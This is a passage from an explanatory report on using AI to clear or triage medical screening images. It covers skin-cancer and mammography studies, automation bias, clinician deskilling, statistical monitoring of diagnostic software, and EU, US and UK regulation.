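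TB does not meet the last two conditions. It can kill within a few years and spread to others in the meantime, and a screening van may never come back. WHO accepted the software anyway, partly because many of the people screened would otherwise have no skilled reader. That reason applies less to English skin clinics, where the alternative to DERM is an appointment with a dermatologist, though perhaps after a delay.

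Skin assessment is therefore the weakest candidate of the five on these conditions. A basal cell carcinoma usually grows slowly enough for a patient to notice it and return, but a melanoma may not. A clinic could add the missing repeat check by photographing cleared lesions again after three months. For the 1,000 referred lesions in the earlier example, this would take 661 more photographs to look for three missed cancers, and it would find only cancers that had visibly changed.

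## What a clinician's check on the machine achieves

A clinician who reviews the cases a machine has cleared will find extra cancers only if the two tend to miss different ones. If each finds 90% of cancers, both might miss the same 10%, and the clinician's review would then find no extra cancers.

### Two opinions on 1,571 lesions

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) shows this overlap for melanoma. Dermatologists at eight German university hospitals examined and diagnosed 1,910 lesions that they suspected of being melanoma. Every lesion was then cut out so that a pathologist could make the definitive diagnosis. The researchers ran six dermoscopic photographs of each lesion through ADAE, an open-source program that combines 90 neural networks and had won an international contest in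 2020. They set ADAE's threshold using one hospital's lesions and tested the program on those from the other seven.

Of the 653 melanomas in the test, ADAE recognised 602, the dermatologists 479, and at least one of the two 623. Of the 918 other lesions, ADAE was right about 618, the dermatologists about 760, and at least one about 833. Both were therefore right about 458 melanomas (602 + 479 − 623) and 545 other lesions (618 + 760 − 833). The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

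| | Melanomas | Other lesions | Share that were melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 458 | 85 | 84% |
| Only ADAE flags | 144 | 215 | 40% |
| Only the dermatologist flags | 21 | 73 | 22% |
| Neither flags | 30 | 545 | 5% |

A service could combine the two opinions by flagging a lesion if either reader flags it, or only if both do:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| ADAE alone | 92.2% | 67.3% |
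| Dermatologist alone | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| Flag if either flags | 95.4% | 59.4% |
| Flag only if both flag | 70.1% | 90.7% |

Heinlein and colleagues report the 95.4% and the 90.7% together and conclude that the combination could do better than ADAE or the dermatologists alone. But the two figures come from opposite rules, and no fixed rule achieves both. Achieving both would require knowing who was right in each of the 453 disagreements.

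The dermatologists recognised 73% of all melanomas but only 21 of the 51 that ADAE missed, or 41%. If their errors had been unrelated to ADAE's, they would have recognised about 37 of the 51. Some melanomas are hard for both people and machines to recognise, so a reviewer's overall sensitivity overstates how many of a machine's misses they will catch. NICE's estimate that review would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to 98% implies that the reviewer catches 60% of DERM's misses. If the reviewer caught 41% of them, sensitivity would rise to about 97%.

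A limitation of the study makes the dermatologists look worse than they were. They had every lesion removed, including the 174 melanomas they had diagnosed as something else, so none of these patients went home with a melanoma because of the wrong diagnosis. The study also left out lesions that the dermatologists didn't find suspicious, and it didn't test how they would have responded to ADAE's result.

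### Who should win a disagreement

The dermatologists had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. On the 425 lesions where they were most confident, the average of their sensitivity and specificity was 90%, compared with 82% for ADAE. On the 36 where they were least confident, it was 51%, no better than guessing, compared with 75% for ADAE.

One option is to use the dermatologist's decision when the dermatologist is confident and ADAE's result otherwise. That rule gives a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 71% when applied to the published percentages. Another option is to refer to the dermatologist only the 240 lesions for which ADAE's result was least certain, which gives a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 78%. Both rules raise fewer false alarms than ADAE alone but miss more melanomas, and using ADAE alone with a higher threshold might have done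 about as well.

A doctor who sees the machine's answer can also do worse than the machine alone. Suppose the dermatologists had seen ADAE's answers and kept their own in a random half of the cases where they disagreed. They would have found about 540 melanomas, 62 fewer than ADAE alone. They would also have raised about 70 fewer false alarms, but few doctors would accept nearly one missed melanoma for each false alarm avoided. A reviewer who can overrule the machine's flags therefore needs to be right much more often than chance, while one who can only add flags can't lose any of the melanomas the machine found.

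### How a wrong answer misleads readers

Reviewers usually know what the machine concluded, and that can change what they see. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

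| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, and nearly a third of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging adds that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been difficult anyway. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled.

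A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), avoids two of these faults by using a commercial product's real mistakes and including unaided readings. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

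The AI had also marked 14 normal mammograms as suspicious, and the readers' specificity on these rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case that suggests why. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did when they could see the AI's highest suspicion score for it, which was 35 out of 100. They may have taken the low score as reassurance, even though the AI had flagged the mammogram.

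The harm from this depends on how many cancers the AI misses. If it misses 10% of them, a fall of 32 percentage points on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. Readers would have to gain about 3.6 points on the other 90% to make up for it. They may well do so in assisted reading, where the AI also marks cancers they would have overlooked. But a clinician who reviews only cleared cases gets no such benefit, because every cancer among them is one the machine missed. Of 30 such cancers, a reviewer with 71% sensitivity would find about 21, and a reviewer with 39% sensitivity would find about 12.

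The prevalence effect may make this worse. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* mentions this effect as a risk of sorting examinations with AI. In the earlier calculation for reviewing DERM's discharges, about one in 17 of all referrals had cancer, but only one in 133 of those DERM cleared.

Not every study finds that readers defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw a first opinion from either a person or AI. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI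 findings strongly swayed inexperienced readers but had no measurable effect on very experienced ones. That result is based on only 30 readings per group.

Older computer-aided detection in mammography is a reason not to assume that assistance works. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that American clinics adopted it widely and insurers paid for it. Studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also says that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI reliably catch each other's errors.

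### Does working with AI erode skill?

Automation bias affects a clinician's judgment of the current case. Over time, clinicians who work with AI every day may also become worse at working without it. They would then be weaker reviewers and less able to take over if the machine failed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done on days when the AI was off. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

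The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination didn't change. The fall was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the 14 male ones, a difference that is hard to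 explain by AI alone.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the same doctors had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors had lost skill, and suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit because the doctors doing the control examinations have lost skill too. But a change in patients or workload would also lower detection rates both with and without AI, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

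In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and they may turn their attention to something more useful, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that are hard to see. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the effect still needs confirmation.

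A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
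| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest any loss may be temporary.

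A loss of skill is therefore possible but unproven, and neither study involved reading screening images. A service can guard against such a loss cheaply. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of staff performance with and without it.

### Making the check more independent

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection against being swayed. His own experiment supports this advice less than one might expect. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of those cases. When they saw it after their own reading,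 they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 33.9%.

Reading an image before seeing the machine's answer can still be worthwhile if the machine is usually right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, seeing the AI's answer improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who were easier to mislead, the threshold is about 42%.

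The more lasting advantage of reading first is that it leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, which it can't do if they saw the AI's answer from the start. The order may also affect how jurors judge a missed disease. But fully reading every case gives up much of the time that the machine was supposed to save.

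Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the AI's answer, roughly halved both rates in Pesapane's experiment, to 17.8% and 17.2%. However, the session with heatmaps came after the one without them, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each answer, teaching users how the system reaches its answers, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Numbers can mislead too, as a low score did when it reassured readers in the Nottingham experiment.

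A service can also hide the machine's diagnosis from the reviewer. The Salford researchers' proposal to simplify DERM's labels is a mild version of this. But hiding the label achieves little if the reviewer sees only cleared cases, because the reviewer can then infer the machine's answer. It is better to mix cleared and flagged cases in one unlabelled queue. This also makes cancer more common in the queue, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

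Test cases are another way to keep reviewers alert and to measure how well they do. A service could slip images of known cancers that the machine once cleared into the normal workload, much as Evans and colleagues did in their prevalence experiment. If a reviewer handles about 4,000 cleared lesions a year, 30 of them cancers, adding 50 test cases would make cancer about two and a half times as common and increase the work by little more than 1%. If the reviewer caught 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a standard error of about 7 points. This estimate would be far more informative than one based on the few real misses among the cleared lesions. Staff would need to make sure that no test image led to a letter to a real patient. Test cases may not reduce misses, though, because the radiologists in that experiment still missed many of the added cancers.

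Limits on pace seem less promising. In PRAIM, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms tagged as normal, so a sudden fall in reading time could be a useful warning sign. But a minimum time per case wouldn't guarantee attention. When the AI had missed the cancer in the Nottingham experiment, readers' sensitivity fell by almost half, but their eyes settled on points in the image only about 6% less often per second. They were probably dismissing things they had looked at, although an average for the whole image can't show whether they looked at the cancer itself.

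### Checking only the doubtful cases

Clinicians could also review the cleared cases that came closest to being flagged. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* suggests testing this because a wrongly cleared case stays missed if no ophthalmologist looks at it. Lowering the threshold for flagging recovered some of the lost sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy with little downside, but helped much less with macular degeneration.

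The German melanoma data give an idea of what such a review could achieve. Heinlein and colleagues sorted lesions into five levels of ADAE's confidence, and their percentages imply these counts:

| ADAE's confidence | Lesions cleared | Melanomas among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 52 | 12 |
| 2 | 157 | 18 |
| 3 | 158 | 12 |
| 4 | 211 | 9 |
| 5 (highest) | 91 | 0 |

A dermatologist who reviewed the two lowest confidence levels would look at 31% of the cleared lesions and see 59% of the missed melanomas. ADAE cleared the other 21 melanomas with more confidence, and only a wider review or the patient's return would reveal them. Melanoma was far more common in this study than in an ordinary clinic, so a clinic would have to test this approach locally before using it.

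### Supervising the system

Checking cases and supervising the system are different jobs. A reviewer may catch a cancer that the machine missed. A supervisor looks at results from many patients to find out whether the machine has become less accurate, for example after a software update or a change of camera. A hospital that stops checking cases still needs to supervise the system, but supervision can't help a patient whose cancer has already gone unnoticed for a year.

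How quickly a supervisor can detect a problem depends mainly on the number of cancers. The standard error of a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* cancers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose a hospital has 5,000 referred lesions a year, of which 300 are cancer, and its machine flags 95% of the cancers. The standard error is then √(0.95 × 0.05/300), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a year's data would usually give an estimate between 92.5% and 97.5%. With only a quarter's data, or 75 cancers, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 90% to 100%.

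The supervisor also needs to set an alarm limit, such as a number of missed cancers per quarter. At 95% sensitivity the hospital expects about four misses a quarter, and at 90% it expects seven or eight. These are the chances that the alarm goes off in a given quarter:

| Alarm limit | Sensitivity still 95% (false alarm) | Sensitivity down to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more misses | 17% | 77% |
| 8 or more misses | 3% | 48% |
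| 10 or more misses | 0.4% | 21% |

With a limit of eight, a hospital would take about two quarters on average to notice that the machine was missing twice as many cancers. Even this limit would cause about four false alarms a year across 30 such hospitals.

These calculations assume that the hospital follows up the patients it discharges, for instance through a cancer registry. Without that follow-up, the alarm will not go off, however bad the machine becomes. With a year's follow-up, results for patients seen in spring arrive the following spring at the earliest.

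A single hospital can't reliably monitor how well the machine works for small groups of patients. If one or two cancers a year occur in patients with dark skin, the hospital would see about 15 in ten years. Even if the machine detected all of them, its true sensitivity in this group could still be as low as 78%.

### Audits and the return to full reading

Because follow-up is slow, a supervisor also needs earlier signs of trouble. The supervisor can see the same day what share of cases the machine clears, what share of images it rejects and how widely its scores are spread. But as with Vara's ATMON, these figures reveal a change of equipment much sooner than they reveal missed cancers.

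In a random audit, a clinician looks directly for missed cancers by rereading a random sample of cleared cases, preferably without knowing that the machine cleared them. If the machine in the example has a specificity of 70%, it clears about 3,300 lesions a year, including 15 cancers. Auditing 10% of these lesions would require 330 extra readings. The sample would include one or two of the cancers on average, with about a 21% chance of including none. If the machine started to miss 30 cancers a year, the sample would include three on average, and the clinician might recognise only one of them.

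One hospital's audit is therefore too small to measure sensitivity, though it may expose an obvious fault, such as the machine clearing lesions that it should have excluded. Combining audits from 30 hospitals is much more useful, because the samples would include about 45 missed cancers in a normal year and 90 if the number doubled. Even auditors who recognised only 41% of them would find about 18 in a normal year and 37 if the number doubled, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

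The sample of cases an auditor reads has to be random, or at least drawn in known proportions. An auditor who reads only doubtful cases finds more cancers but can't tell how many remain among the rest. A good compromise is to read every doubtful case and a random tenth of the others, then multiply the number of cancers found in that tenth by ten to estimate the total among the others.

An alarm is useful only if the hospital has decided in advance how to respond. The safest response is to stop autonomous clearing and have clinicians read every case until someone finds the cause. Staff should also reread the cases the machine has cleared since its results were last known to be sound. For one quarter, that means rereading about 830 lesions, which would take about 138 hours at 10 minutes each.

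Full reading would then take about 11 extra hours of dermatologist time a week for as long as the problem lasted. A hospital that adopted the machine because it couldn't recruit dermatologists may not have those hours. It would have to arrange cover in advance, for instance with a remote reading service, or its patients would go back to waiting.

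## Who is allowed to make the decision

A licence allows a person to practise, and a certificate allows a manufacturer to sell a device for an intended use. Neither fully determines whether software may clear a patient without a clinician looking at the screening image. Laws on radiation, mammography and personal data also affect this, and they differ between countries and kinds of image.

### A licence and a certificate

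| | Clinician's licence | Device certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Medical degree, supervised training, examinations | Technical documents, clinical data on the product |
| Scope | Medicine in general | One product and its intended use |
| Continuing checks | Appraisal and renewal | Audits, safety reports, incident reports |
| Changes in method | At the doctor's discretion | A significant change needs a new assessment |
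| Response to failure | Conditions on practice, suspension, loss of licence | Correction, suspension or withdrawal of the product |
| Duty to each patient | Personal | None on the device's part |

A dermatologist can revise their view of what a suspicious mole looks like without approval from the UK's General Medical Council, but a manufacturer that retrains its software to make the same change may need a new assessment. American law goes further and generally lets doctors use a legally sold device for purposes its manufacturer never tested when treating their own patients.

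Certifying a product involves a stricter test of accuracy than qualifying as a doctor. A manufacturer has to submit measurements of how its product performs, whereas a doctor can qualify without anyone measuring what proportion of cases they detect. Screening programmes partly make up for this by setting minimum caseloads for their readers and auditing them.

A licence, however, makes a named person answerable for each patient. A dermatologist who notices a second, more dangerous lesion at the edge of a photograph has to do something about it, even though the GP asked only about the first. Doctors must also tell patients when something has gone wrong, and an instruction from a manager doesn't excuse unsafe care. A manufacturer's duties mostly concern the product as a whole. Software with a sensitivity of 95% will miss one cancer in 20 even when it works as certified.

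This personal duty protects only the patients whom the clinician sees.

Withdrawing a device also causes wider disruption than suspending a doctor. After a medical board suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients need someone else, but a regulator that withdraws a device leaves every clinic relying on it in need of replacement readers at the same time. This may make the regulator slower to act.

### European device classes

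The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body has to assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents before a product in class IIa or higher goes on sale.

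Vara's software for clearing mammograms is in class IIb, according to MedTech Dive. Skin Analytics announced a class III certificate for DERM in 2025. The difference is hard to explain from the wording of the rule, since a missed breast cancer and a missed melanoma can both be fatal. A manufacturer could argue that a screening result only sorts women and isn't a diagnosis, but that argument is weaker when no radiologist will look at the images the software clears.

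A product's class affects how much scrutiny it gets. In class IIb, the notified body can examine the documents for a representative sample of a manufacturer's range, while in class III it examines them for every device. A class III manufacturer must generally run a clinical investigation and must publish a summary of the product's safety and clinical performance. Outsiders could have judged the evidence for Vara's autonomous clearing more easily if the company had needed to publish such a summary.

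Certificates currently last for up to five years, and manufacturers in both classes update a safety report annually. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing these checks, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. Certificates would no longer run on a fixed five-year cycle, notified bodies would carry out routine audits only every two years, and manufacturers would update the safety report every two years after the first. The deadline for reporting certain serious incidents would increase from 15 days to 30. Some software would also move to a lower class, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*.

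The proposal would replace the expiry date with periodic reviews based on risk, so it doesn't end supervision. But a two-year interval is long for software that its maker may update several times in that period.

### Whether the AI Act requires a person to see each case

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI-enabled medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that these devices are high-risk.

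The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for faults, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

None of this requires a person to check every result. The article requires that only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must usually confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required a human check on every medical image too, but they didn't. On this reading, a screening programme may let software clear mammograms if trained people supervise the system.

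The wording does allow a stricter reading, because overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". If nobody opens a cleared mammogram, nobody has a reason to reverse that result, so overseers can't use this power in practice. But the article qualifies their powers with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a court would probably accept supervision of the whole system if it was good enough to detect missed cancers. Statistics on how many women the software clears each day wouldn't be enough to detect them.

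Vara claims that its ATMON monitoring system helps it meet the oversight requirement, but this claim is largely untested because the requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

#### Which date applies to medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products that other EU safety laws already cover, under Annex I. Medical devices fall under Annex I, so the date for screening software is 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Annex III's entry on emergency triage does not cover software that sorts mammograms or referred moles.

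If a manufacturer sold a model of a system in the EU before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this may apply to many screening programmes. The exemption could discourage manufacturers from improving their software, since a better model might have to meet the new duties.

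To reduce overlap with device law, the amendment also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited where device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission can limit the oversight article, but it may not lower the overall level of protection.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would take medical devices out of most of the high-risk regime. It would move them to a part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed a version of the reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee wants to drop duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules tailored to medical AI.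 It also wants health institutions to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states, so none of this is law yet.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes the move. It argues that hospitals already use these systems, and that copying the safeguards into device law would make them depend on later legislation with no guaranteed date or content. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, replies in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that notified bodies could then assess the AI requirements alongside the rest of the device and its clinical use. The association concedes that concern about a gap between the two regimes is legitimate. Health Action International's argument about urgency has been somewhat weaker since July, when the AI Act's own safeguards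 were postponed to 2028. Its concern about content remains, because legislators have agreed the text of the oversight article but nobody has written the replacement.

#### Data protection

EU data protection law may come closer to giving patients a right to a human reader. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision uses health data, it generally needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Whether an all-clear has a significant effect is debatable. It changes little if it is correct but may delay treatment by months if it is wrong, and the programme doesn't know which is true when it sends the letter. A programme that clears people without human review would therefore be safest asking for consent and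 offering a human reading to anyone who refuses.

### Assisting and autonomous devices in the United States

In the United States, the FDA decides which devices a manufacturer may sell, and the states decide who may practise medicine. The FDA's regulations divide radiology software according to what it leaves to the clinician:

- Detection software marks suspicious areas, and isn't meant to replace a radiologist's review.
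- Diagnostic software describes a lesion that someone has found, and the clinician makes the diagnosis.
- Triage software moves urgent images up the queue, but may not remove any image from it.

"Triage" in Vara's European certificate therefore covers software that closes a case without a radiologist, whereas the FDA's category covers only software that changes the order in which radiologists read cases.

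Autonomous retinal software such as IDx-DR has its own regulatory category, for "diagnostic screening". Its manufacturers have to show the software's sensitivity and specificity, and that clinic staff can take good enough photographs. Makers of many assisting devices must show that clinicians read more accurately with the software than without it. A manufacturer can't make an assisting device autonomous just by rewriting the label, because evidence that radiologists do better with a machine doesn't show how well the machine does alone.

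AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* describes a letter that the American College of Radiology and the RSNA sent some years ago, asking the FDA to be cautious about autonomous software in radiology. They argued that no research-based criteria existed for showing that such software would work across different clinics, and that published studies often found poor performance in mixed patient populations. These concerns are reasonable, and DERM's different specificities in Birmingham and West Suffolk illustrate them. But the two organisations represent the people whose work the software would replace, so they have an interest in the outcome.

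#### The mammography law

The rules on who may interpret mammograms are stricter than those for other images. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a physician has to interpret every mammogram. That physician needs a state licence, and either board certification or at least three months of formal training in mammography. Before starting, they also need 60 hours of education in the subject and 240 supervised readings. Afterwards, they must read at least 960 mammograms every two years, an average of 480 a year, which is less than a tenth of the English minimum.

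Each American mammography facility must compare its positive mammograms with biopsy results for each physician at least once a year. It must also review earlier images if it learns that a patient has developed breast cancer. But it doesn't have to follow up every patient its physicians cleared, so a radiologist's recorded sensitivity, like a machine's, may not account for every missed cancer.

An American clinic therefore couldn't use software the way Vara's European certificate allows. FDA authorisation wouldn't be enough, because the Act itself requires a physician, and only Congress can change the Act.

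#### State law

Other images have no equivalent federal rule, but state laws on the practice of medicine still matter. New York defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease or physical condition. Only licensed or otherwise legally authorised people may practise, and unauthorised practice is a crime. Read literally, the law seems to forbid a machine from diagnosing anything.

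IDx-DR can fit such laws if one treats it as a test that a licensed doctor orders, like a blood count from a laboratory machine. The doctor remains responsible for the patient's care, even though no one interprets the eye photographs. The same approach might work for a chest X-ray, but it becomes harder to defend as the software checks for more conditions, because a statement that a whole scan is normal is more like a radiologist's opinion than a laboratory result.

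### The dispute in New York

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a Crain's New York Business panel on 25 March 2026, he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI." Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready* reports that he made this conditional on a change in regulation. Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) describes his plan for AI to read each image first and for radiologists to look only at those that seem abnormal.

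His main reasons were cost and access, since radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown. Sandra Scott, the chief executive of One Brooklyn Health, said such a change would be a "game-changer" for her hospitals, which serve many poor patients.

According to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, Lubarsky, another executive on the panel, said that a negative result from AI was wrong only about three times in 10,000 for women not at high risk, and that the technology was "better than human beings". Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that phrase to Katz.

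Three in 10,000 is a negative predictive value of 99.97%, which is less decisive than it sounds because most women screened don't have breast cancer. If six in 1,000 have it, clearing every woman without reading her mammogram would be wrong 60 times in 10,000. Reducing that to three would still be a large improvement. In England, though, where two experts read each mammogram, many more than three women in 10,000 develop symptoms of breast cancer within three years of screening. Some of those cancers grew after the mammogram, but a figure as low as three suggests that the follow-up was short or that the count included only cancers radiologists found. The figure can't show that AI is better than radiologists unless the cancers radiologists miss are counted in the same way.

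Radiologists and other doctors responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, called Katz's comments "undeniable proof that confidently uninformed hospital administrators are a danger to patients". The Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, accepted technology that strengthens doctors' judgement but opposed any that replaces it. Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful at a radiology meeting on 12 April, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

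Katz's critics are right that his plan goes further than the evidence. PRAIM is the closest large study to his proposal for mammograms, and its radiologists still read every examination. It also took place in Germany, where radiologists recall far fewer women than in the United States. One radiologist usually reads each American mammogram, so his plan would leave most of them with no human reader. But an appeal to professional judgement doesn't answer his argument about access. If a hospital can't afford enough radiologists, some patients will wait longer or go without a scan.

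Regulation is also a bigger obstacle than Katz implied. For mammograms, his plan needs an authorised product, an Act of Congress and a reading of New York's medical practice law that permits it. For X-rays of other parts of the body, it would not need an Act of Congress, but it would need evidence for each kind of abnormality the software is supposed to rule out.

### Devices and X-rays in the United Kingdom

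A manufacturer must register a medical device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before selling it in Great Britain. Registration only records who makes the product and what it is. Evidence about the device comes from a separate conformity assessment, which an approved body carries out for all but the lowest-risk devices. British rules still follow an older European system that puts some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, so its manufacturer can certify it without outside review. Britain also accepts many devices with a European certificate.

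Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report problems. None of these rules obliges the health service to use a certified product. NICE's conditions for DERM, including clinician review for patients with black or brown skin, apply in addition to these rules.

British law protects professional titles and restricts particular activities, such as prescribing, but unlike New York law, it doesn't generally reserve diagnosis for doctors. Specially trained radiographers can therefore read screening mammograms in England, while in the United States only physicians may read them.

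X-rays have their own rules, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017. The employer, usually a hospital trust, must ensure that a clinical evaluation of each exposure is recorded. The people who evaluate images need suitable training and the employer's formal authorisation. On an ordinary reading, software can't hold that role because it isn't a person whom an employer could train or authorise. A hospital might argue that supervising the software counts as evaluating every image it clears, but that is hard to reconcile with a duty that applies to each exposure.

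These regulations don't cover photographs of the skin or retina, which involve no ionising radiation. This helps to explain why English hospitals can let DERM discharge patients without a clinician's review, while the EDITH trial has at least one expert read every mammogram. The distinction has little to do with accuracy or risk, since breast screening uses more standardised images than skin assessment and invites women back for further screening.

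#### The reform of device rules

A commission set up to advise the government published 44 recommendations for regulating AI in healthcare on 10 September 2026 (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). Its remit covered clinical practice and accountability as well as devices (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*). The government accepted all 44 on 6 October and promised new legislation (Gowling WLG, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026), but its response did not immediately change the law (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026). The MHRA has instead set ten priorities for the following year, including stronger checks after a product goes on sale.

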